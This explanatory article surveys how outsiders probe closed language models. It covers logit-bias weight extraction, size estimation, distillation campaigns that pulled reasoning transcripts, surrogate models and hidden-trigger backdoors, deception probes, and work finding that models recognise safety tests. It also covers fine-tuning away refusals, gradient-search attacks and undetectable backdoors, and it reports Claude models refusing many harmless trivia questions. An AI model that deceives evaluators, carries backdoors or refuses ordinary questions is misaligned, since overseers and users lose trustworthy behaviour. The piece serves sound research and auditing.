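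The guess, which assumes that the hidden dimension is a power of two, is less certain than the measurement. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. A hidden dimension of 4,608 would fit the raw measurement and, like most hidden dimensions, is a multiple of 128. OpenAI asked the other team not to publish the number, so it hasn't been publicly confirmed.

Inferring a model's total size from its hidden dimension is even less certain. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about 7 billion weights. But GPT-3.5-turbo could have had many more if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few for each token.

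The set of outputs that a model can produce serves as a signature that could help outsiders hold providers to account. Even slight changes to the model's last layer alter this signature. In tests on a small open model, Pythia-70M, an output matched only the version of the model that produced it, and not even the versions saved just before and after it in training. A customer could use the signature to notice unannounced changes. If the logits change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model, whereas a new signature suggests that it has retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence, although the company could hide this by retraining the model slightly.

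### Permission, disclosure and tighter APIs

Carlini and colleagues obtained OpenAI's approval before recovering any weights and deleted the data afterwards. They had no such permission for other companies' models. They also warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, including Google, whose PaLM-2 model had the same weakness.

According to the web post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the researchers had known of the method since 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the companies in December and waited the customary 90 days. Google changed its API, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers then published. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

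Google and OpenAI both restricted queries that used logit bias and log-probabilities together. Recovery is still possible because logit bias alone reveals the logits, but it is slower, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that it costs about ten times as much. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the possible outputs of a model like GPT-3.5-turbo would cost between $410 and $2,724 with log-probabilities, depending on how consistent the API's answers were, and about $16,400 without them.

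Removing logit bias was the more effective defence, and in 2024 there was no known way around it. But customers used the setting for legitimate purposes, such as blocking unwanted words. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of openness outweighed the harm to providers, so they recommended no change to the APIs. By 2026, however, major models no longer accepted the queries used to obtain the 2024 result, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026).

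Providers could also keep the settings and disguise the model's hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768, appear to have one of 1,024 by adding a little random noise in extra directions. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* proposes a similar defence, which alters the logits slightly so that an attacker gets the wrong dimension.

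### What a single log-probability still reveals

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated what an outsider can learn when the API returns only the log-probability of the token the model generated. Their method, NightVision, estimates the model's hidden dimension, number of layers and total number of weights, but doesn't recover any of the weights.

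NightVision estimates the hidden dimension with the same counting argument as the 2024 work. Without logit bias, however, an outsider sees a token's log-probability only when the model outputs that token. The method therefore needs an enormous number of samples to fill in enough of the table of log-probabilities, and the sharp drop in the data becomes a gradual slope that is harder to read.

It estimates a model's depth, the number of layers *L*, from response times. On long inputs, the time before the first token appears is roughly proportional to *L* × *ℓ*² × *d*, where *ℓ* is the length of the input and *d* the hidden dimension. The team measured this relationship on models of known depth, and could then estimate *L* for another model from its timings and hidden dimension. If the model has a typical architecture, its total number of weights follows from *L* and *d*.

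The team tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion weights. The average error for the hidden dimension was 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve, but the worst errors were between 49% and 64%. For models with more than 3 billion weights, depth and total size were off by about 53% on average, so a model with 8 billion weights might appear to have 4 or 12 billion. For smaller models, the error often exceeded 100%.

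The 53% figure is for an outsider who already knows the hidden dimension. When the researchers used their own estimates of it for the larger models, with about 800 billion tokens per model, the average errors were about 40% for hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for total size.

Cost is the biggest obstacle. NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of weights, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method would use. If a provider charged $1 per million tokens, three approximate numbers would cost at least $200,000. The largest tests used up to a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts. At a thousand requests a second, 20 billion requests would take almost eight months, which would give a provider plenty of time to notice.

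Ellis and colleagues describe their assumptions as typical of current commercial APIs, but some are stricter than that. Their method needs log-probabilities and a temperature setting of 2, and OpenAI's o3-generation reasoning models support neither, according to Microsoft's documentation. The team also measured its timings on models it ran on known equipment. A commercial service may use different hardware and share it among many customers, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the timing method across varied conditions. The results are good evidence that a single log-probability contains information about a model's architecture, but weaker evidence that anyone could extract that information from a leading closed model at a reasonable price.

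### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Two other methods published in 2026 need only the text of a model's answers. Both rely on the fact that a model has to store what it memorises in its weights, so a model that has memorised more is probably larger.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. A model can't deduce such a year. Specifying one of the roughly 500 years between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and earlier research suggests that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, each date takes four or five weights to store. Better training methods can make a small model reason like a larger one, but Li found no sign that newer models store more facts than older ones of the same size.

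Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and measured how scores rose with the number of weights in 93 open models. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. A closed model's score therefore gives an estimate of its size, with a 90% range from about 3.2 times smaller to about 3.2 times larger.

| Model | Estimated number of weights | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
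| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

The highest estimates in the table are more uncertain than their ranges suggest, because Li had hardly any open models with more than a trillion weights for calibration and had to extrapolate. At the bottom of the table, the figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably much too low, because the model often declines to answer when unsure and refusals are scored as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at one of the harder levels, while its predecessor refused 15%.

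The estimates also depend on how the test scores wrong answers. Two outside reviewers of an earlier version found that the scoring differed from its description and that the results for leading models changed considerably with the penalty for errors. Li responded by removing the penalty and publishing the alternatives, which make the size estimates for some companies' models two or three times larger or smaller.

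In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimated model size using famous texts instead of obscure facts. Models had to supply the next word in fragments of 37 works, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the Bible, which almost every developer's training data contains many times over. This took 123,000 prompts per model and a few million tokens, tens of thousands of times fewer than NightVision used.

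Nikolić claims only lower bounds on the number of weights. In a test on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, every bound was correct, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. One model with a trillion weights received a bound of 111 billion. For closed models, the method gives lower bounds of 433 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Nikolić takes the difference as a sign that Anthropic has made its models larger while OpenAI has improved models of a fixed size. The bounds are too loose to support that conclusion, since a model with a bound of 111 billion could have 130 billion weights or a trillion.

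The two methods can give very different figures for the same model. For one of OpenAI's "mini" models, Nikolić reports a lower bound of 12 billion weights, while Li's estimate at the time was 137 billion. Both could be right, since a lower bound may be far below the true size, but together they show little more than that the model probably has over 12 billion weights.

### Knowing the size without knowing the weights

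Someone who knows how many weights a model has still knows almost nothing about their values. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 each come in a version with 70 billion weights, yet the two give different answers because Meta trained them differently. Writing down the number 7 billion takes about 33 bits, while writing down 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits.

A model's size is still commercially sensitive because it indicates roughly what the model costs to run and lets outsiders judge whether a rival's better results come from better methods or just from more weights. Knowing the hidden dimension and depth would also help anyone attempting a fuller recovery, but an estimate that is off by 23% leaves the architecture uncertain, and the other obstacles described above would remain even if the architecture were known.

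Outsiders can also identify a model, or learn how two models are related, without learning any weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security research on hosted models, describes a tool called LLMmap that identifies which of 42 known model versions is behind an application. It needs eight exchanges and is right more than 95% of the time. Li compared the wrong answers that models gave to obscure questions. Models from different companies almost never gave the same wrong answer, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did on 56% of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they share underlying weights. For many pairs of models, the comparison rests on a few dozen shared errors or fewer, and outsiders cannot check the result for a closed model.

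## Why an imitation of a model is not a recovery of its weights

A company that wants a model as good as a rival's doesn't need the rival's weights, or even an estimate of how many there are. It can collect the rival model's answers and train its own model to give similar ones, which is called distillation. The terms used for copying a model can be confusing, because "model extraction" and "theft" don't necessarily mean that anyone has obtained its weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, uses "model extraction" for any replication of a private model through queries, and US officials have described distillation as theft.

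### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The distiller sends queries to the teacher through an API, saves each one with its answer, and trains the student to make those answers more probable. Suppose the teacher continues "The cat sat on the" with "mat", and the student gives "mat" a probability of 20%. The student's error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, 1.61. Training changes the student's weights a little at a time to reduce the average error over all the saved answers. If the probability of "mat" rises to 70%, the error on this example falls to 0.36. The distiller never sees or calculates any of the teacher's weights.

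The nine-weight network from the first section can serve as a small teacher. If the student is a single neuron with three weights and the distiller makes three queries, only one set of student weights fits all three answers. That student multiplies the first input by 1.5 and the second by −3, then adds 0.5.

| Inputs | Teacher's output | Student's output | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
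| 3, 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 4, 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 1, 3 | 3 | −7 | No |

The student has a third as many weights as the teacher and no hidden layer, yet its output matches the teacher's exactly wherever neuron A is on and neuron B is off. The inputs 1 and 3 switch B on, and the student's output is badly wrong for them.

A student model, trained to imitate a teacher model, can be much smaller than its teacher. Diao and colleagues used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights as the teacher for mathematics and programming. Their students were open models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba with 7 or 8 billion weights each. A student with about 2% as many weights as its teacher cannot contain a copy of them. Even if the two models had identical architectures, their weights would almost certainly differ, because many sets of weights can produce the same answers.

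Providers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Copying a single skill usually takes far less data than copying a model's general behaviour, so a distiller with little time will focus on the most valuable skills.

### The reported campaigns

Since early 2025, OpenAI has complained that rivals distill its models. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies it accuses would have needed indirect access.

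Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

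The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent or proxy accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
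| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The totals can't be used as a ranking because the periods they cover differ too much. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, while Moonshot averaged about 250,000 if its campaign ran for the full three months. The June and September figures for Alibaba also overlap, so they can't be added.

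Of the other two companies, Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax had set up a resale service through a shell company to collect them. Most of the accused companies reached Claude through resellers that open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' queries with those of unrelated customers.

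According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Those customers were using Claude itself, not an imitation of it. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

### What the companies obtained

According to Anthropic, the companies collected Claude's answers and transcripts of its reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. Anthropic normally hides the full reasoning because it is valuable training material. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

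Training one model to imitate another does not recover the original's weights. Liu and colleagues needed about 37,000 queries per weight to recover deep networks. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude would yield roughly 4,000 weights, even if Claude returned the precise numerical outputs that the method needs. The same exchanges do provide a very large collection of worked examples for training another model.

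The evidence that someone collected these answers is fairly specific. In February, Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In September, Anthropic said Alibaba had used the reasoning transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. But Anthropic holds the underlying logs and competes with the companies it accuses. Its February statement also cited the campaigns to argue for US export controls on chips.

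It is much less clear how much the rivals' models gained. The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest public claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

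The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either existed. Only later updates to DeepSeek's models could have used answers from those two models.

A watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, can provide better evidence. Diao and colleagues cite research showing that traces of a teacher's watermark survive in a student trained on the watermarked text. Researchers can detect these traces even when that text is a small fraction of the training data. Anthropic's two statements include no such test of the accused models.

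### The replies

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Anthropic's Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

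Xian's point is a good argument against the idea that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable. It is a weaker argument against the claim that Moonshot used Fable's answers late in training, because that stage can be quick. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies later said that Moonshot had used significant Fable 5 data for K3, but Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions only Anthropic's Opus models by name.

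Several AI experts told Shen's readers in public posts that the officials had offered no evidence and that a model's outputs aren't protected by copyright. Whether the companies broke Anthropic's terms of service is a separate question of contract. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that the Chinese government also rejected the accusation and said the country's AI sector had made its progress independently.

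Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

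Providers defend against distillation by blocking suspicious accounts and showing users only a summary of a model's reasoning. Diao and colleagues propose linking the randomness in answers to similar queries from different accounts, so that a distiller learns less from each extra account while an ordinary user notices no difference.

### Using a surrogate as evidence

An investigator who can't obtain a closed model's weights might also distil it and examine the copy. The copy is then a surrogate, a model built to stand in for one that can't be examined directly. The investigator holds all its weights and can keep running it after the provider has changed or withdrawn the original. The case for treating it as evidence runs as follows:

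1. The surrogate gives the same answers as the original on the inputs tested.
2. The input in dispute resembles those inputs.
3. So the surrogate shows what the original would do with the disputed input.

An investigator can measure how often an imitation agrees with the original model on tested inputs. If the two models agree on all of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, the investigator can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs of the same kind.

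That calculation assumes that the original's answers are genuine. An investigator who sends thousands of systematic queries looks much like a distiller, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A surrogate trained on altered answers would imitate behavior that ordinary users don't see. Answers can also be relayed from another model. If Anthropic's account is right, a surrogate trained on Kimi's answers in mid-2026 might partly have copied Claude.

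Resemblance is harder to establish. In the nine-weight example, the inputs 1 and 3 look as ordinary as 2 and 1, but they switch on a neuron that none of the three queries used. With a language model, the student may never have learned the disputed behaviour. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from it. A student trained on Claude's programming answers might therefore comply with a dangerous request that Claude would refuse, which would make it misleading evidence in a dispute about that refusal.

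### A model with a hidden trigger

Suppose a lender uses a closed model to assess loan applications, and someone has given it a backdoor, so that it approves any application containing a particular five-token phrase, called the trigger. An investigator collects the model's decisions on 10,000 ordinary applications, none of which contains the trigger, and trains a surrogate that agrees with every decision. A fraudster with no income then submits an application containing the trigger. The original model approves it, but the surrogate rejects it because it never learned that the phrase matters. The investigator wrongly concludes that the original model can't have been responsible for the approval.

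The fraudulent application may differ from an ordinary one in only five tokens, so by most measures it closely resembles the tested inputs. More testing helps little. If one application in a million contained the phrase by chance, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 1% chance of including it, and the investigator would need about three million for a 95% chance. Whoever planted the backdoor would probably choose a rarer phrase, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token sequences.

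Wang and Luan cite an experiment in which planting a backdoor in a model made later extraction less effective. A surrogate may therefore be least reliable for a model that someone has tampered with.

If an investigator already has the fraudulent application and the original model is still running unchanged, they can submit the application with and without the phrase and compare the decisions. This requires no surrogate. Adding the application to the surrogate's training data would be less useful. The surrogate would approve it only because the investigator had trained it to, so its weights would not reliably show why the original model approved it.

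Dehghantanha and Homayoun reach a similar conclusion with an imagined case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. A regulator with only black-box access can use a surrogate to show that the harmful behaviour is systematic. But the regulator can't tell whether the cause is in the model (such as a backdoor or poisoned training data) or in the inputs (such as instructions hidden in a document). They rate such findings as low-confidence and expect courts to be least willing to admit them.

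They also list the lack of uncertainty measures for surrogate findings as an open research problem. The 0.03% figure above shows why the problem is difficult. It measures how often two models disagree on a type of input, but a court would want to know how likely the surrogate is to be right about one particular input, and whether it behaves as it does for the same reason as the original. It is fair to call confidence in such a finding low, but that doesn't give an opposing expert a number to check.

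A surrogate is more useful for choosing inputs to test on the original. Wang and Luan note that attackers use copied models to design inputs that will fool a system. An investigator can similarly search a surrogate's weights and activations for inputs likely to cause problems, then submit them to the original. Any finding then depends on the original's outputs, so the surrogate's errors only waste queries. The search would still miss the lender's backdoor, because the surrogate never learned it.

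## What can be learned by examining the weights

An investigator who obtains a closed model's actual weights doesn't need a surrogate. They can run the disputed input on the original model as often as they like and record every activation. But they still have to work out what the weights do, which is the subject of a field called interpretability. Its methods are suited to different questions, and most require much more than the file of weights.

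### Loading and running the model

To run a model at a practical speed, an analyst first needs processors with enough memory to hold all its weights. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights, so at the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, it needs 70 GB. One widely used type of data-centre processor has 80 GB.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB processors at 16 bits |
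|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | 1 |
| Largest Qwen3.5 model mentioned above | 397 billion | 794 GB | 199 GB | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, by Li's estimate | 4.7 trillion | 9,400 GB | 2,350 GB | 118 |

These figures cover the weights alone, and processing long texts takes extra memory for activations. The last row could be off by a factor of three either way. Rounding the weights to 4 bits saves three quarters of the memory but changes the model slightly, which is a drawback if the analyst has to testify about what the original did.

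Once the model is running, the analyst can send unlimited queries to a version that never changes, and can see every logit instead of only the top 20. They can also test the model without the provider's filters. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can study those filters separately with black-box access, so a refusal might come from either the filter or the model.

The analyst can also change an activation partway through a run to see what depends on it, a method called activation patching. In the nine-weight network, when the inputs are 2 and 1, neuron B is 0 and the output is 0.5. When the inputs are 1 and 3, B is 2. If the analyst repeats the first run but sets B to 2, the output becomes 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 − 1 = 4.5, so the change in B alone adds 4. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use patching on a model that reveals a password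 whenever a trigger word comes first. The analyst scrambles the input, then restores the original activations one layer at a time to find the layer that brings the password back.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. For any one text, the model's predictions seem to depend mostly on a small share of the neurons, which makes it somewhat easier to study than its size suggests.

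### Reading the activations

Analysts use a probe, a simple formula fitted to labelled examples, to find out whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of 2, and its activations are (1, 2) and (0, 1) for two honest answers and (3, 1) and (4, 2) for two deceptive ones. Subtracting the second number from the first gives −1 for both honest answers and 2 for both deceptive ones, so a positive result indicates deception. But if another kind of deception produces (1, 3), the formula gives −2, and the analyst mistakes the answer for an honest one.

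Real probes, which combine thousands of numbers, fail in much the same way. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes raised false alarms on honest answers and sometimes picked up irrelevant patterns, even in straightforward cases. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. The best single probe for all types of deception improved AUC by 0.032, or about three more correct rankings in every 100 pairs. Matching a probe to each type improved it by 0.108, but this figure is an upper bound because they chose the matched probes after seeing the results. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that an analyst who knows the type of deception in advance could reach it, though an investigator of an unexplained incident often won't know the type.

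Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. To check, an analyst can shift the activations in the direction the probe found and see whether the answers change. A negative result can also be informative. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations, though a more complex classifier might succeed where a simple one failed.

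A probe can find only what the analyst thought to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns activations into sentences without the analyst choosing a question in advance. Anthropic trains two extra copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from those words alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the words must contain much of the same information. The accompanying technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), reports that the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

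Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude represents a safety test as a test without writing that it is one. It found them 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. Auditors care about this because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Nobody can check the percentages against a known answer, but the signs became rarer when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the measurement were sound.

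The descriptions of activations can be wrong. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit and a carrot quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 3 million tokens.

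### Tracing features and circuits

Other methods aim to show how a model gets from one step to the next. They often analyse features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "Texas" or "rivers". Researchers turned to features because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. To find features, researchers train a second network to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary.

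A circuit is a group of features that together produce a behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method for finding circuits. The method replaces parts of a model with more interpretable parts trained to approximate the originals. Analysts run a prompt through this replacement model and draw a graph of which features influenced which others. They read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and sort the features into labelled groups.

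Sorting a graph's features into groups can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to do it for about $0.05 on small graphs and $0.60 on dense ones. They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In 97 of 100 prompts of this kind, the automated method found a group of features for the unstated middle step. The right answer became less probable when the researchers suppressed that group and more probable when they amplified it.

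Patel and colleagues also labelled 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, work that would take a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A second language model picked ten for human review, and the researchers judged two of those interesting. The capitals task is a relatively easy test, since the analyst knows the middle step in advance. The automatic labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture steps that earlier research had identified.

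Like a surrogate, a replacement model can produce the right output through different computations from the original's. Barez and colleagues warn that it may contain features and circuits that the original lacks. Finding no circuit for deception in the replacement also doesn't prove that the original has none.

Some researchers now think they can skip the replacement and study neurons directly. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a description, another model could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. On texts where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that could be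 undone.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) goes further and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Cammarata, who also worked on the Qwen study, calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, analysts will have a much better starting point, but they will still have to explain how billions of weights connect those neurons.

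### Comparing a model before and after training

An analyst who has two versions of a model can study what a stage of training changed. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where the changes are but not what they do, so researchers usually run both versions on the same texts and compare the activations. The analyst can ignore everything the versions share, whereas *Circuit Tracing* and similar work try to explain a whole computation.

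This works well when the training was narrow, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026) studied ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights that researchers had trained to have a peculiarity, such as believing a false fact or playing a game with a forbidden word. Their method reliably isolated the activation patterns that caused the trained-in behaviour, and they could use those patterns to reduce it.

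In practice, providers train a model on many subjects at once, which makes the comparison harder. *Diff Mining* criticises earlier methods for needing too much computation or explaining complex fine-tuning poorly. Its own method needs less computation and was able to separate the subjects when a model had been fine-tuned on two.

Some apparent differences between models also come from the tool used to compare them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial test with known answers, in which one supposed sign of a difference between models appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true factors but disappeared when it had 4,096 entries for 450. An analyst who varied the models but not the dictionary could mistake such a pattern for a result of training.

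The comparison also requires the earlier version's weights, which a provider may not have released or kept.

### Fine-tuning and gradients

Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability to comply. With the weights, an analyst can fine-tune a copy to stop refusing and then measure what it can do. A small number of examples has been enough to undo most safety training. A harmful ability that appears after a few examples was probably there already, but if it takes thousands, the analyst may have taught the model something new. If nothing appears, the analyst may have fine-tuned the model badly. Casper and colleagues note that developers often spend weeks or months finding the right settings, so an outside analyst gains a lot from seeing the developer's code.

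Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. A standard method stores about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also tracks how it is adjusting each one. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B this way takes about 560 GB, or seven 80 GB processors, while running it takes one. Other methods use less memory because they leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones.

Analysts can also use the weights to search for inputs that make a model fail. The main tool is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input number rose slightly. In the nine-weight network at the inputs 2 and 1, only neuron A is on, so the gradient is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the first input and 3 × −1 = −3 for the second. Lowering the second input slightly would therefore raise the output. An analyst with the weights can calculate all of these numbers in one backward pass through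 the network, whereas an analyst with black-box access would need a separate query to estimate each one.

Gradient search is harder with text because a token can't be changed slightly. Researchers have developed approximations, which often produce gibberish-looking strings that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by 2024 had been found by gradient search on an open model and then tried on the closed ones. Analysts can also search for harmful activations instead of harmful texts, which is easier, but they may find failures that no actual text would cause.

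Gradients also speed up the search for circuits. Patching requires a separate run to test each connection between a model's components. Barez and colleagues describe a method that estimates the effects of patching every connection from just two forward passes and one backward pass, with some loss of accuracy.

### How much the methods explain

Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. That figure applies only to a single task, such as completing a repeated sequence, on examples the researchers chose. The similar figure for Anthropic's method instead measures how well a description can reproduce an activation. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much of a large model's total behaviour researchers understand.

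The computation needed to trace circuits rises steeply with model size. Training the replacement parts for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues consider the method impractical for leading models. At least one other method is practical at that scale, since Anthropic has used its activation descriptions on Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic has the weights, the computers and a specialist team, and few auditors or courts have any of these.

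A careful explanation can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation in 2023. A second argued in 2024 that this explanation missed part of the mechanism, and in 2025 a third showed that both accounts were incomplete. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers had ample time to examine them.

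For this reason, Barez and colleagues want analysts to state how much of the model they examined. The evidence can support "We found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest scores", but not "No deception circuit exists", which is a claim about the whole model. They also warn that the tools can fail silently on unfamiliar inputs. A monitoring system that no longer tracks the right feature gives no error message, so the failure looks the same as finding no problem.

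### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Some limits on inspection would remain even with better tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone training certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection can detect, even with access to all the weights.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 constructions of backdoors that inspectors can't detect even with the weights cover only networks with one hidden layer. They prove a stronger result for deeper networks of a restricted type, in which even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector tell a tampered network from an untampered one. Other researchers have extended the theory to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe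 those versions as far from practical. The proofs mean that an inspector can't offer a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor. They concern deliberate tampering, so they don't show that accidental faults are undetectable.

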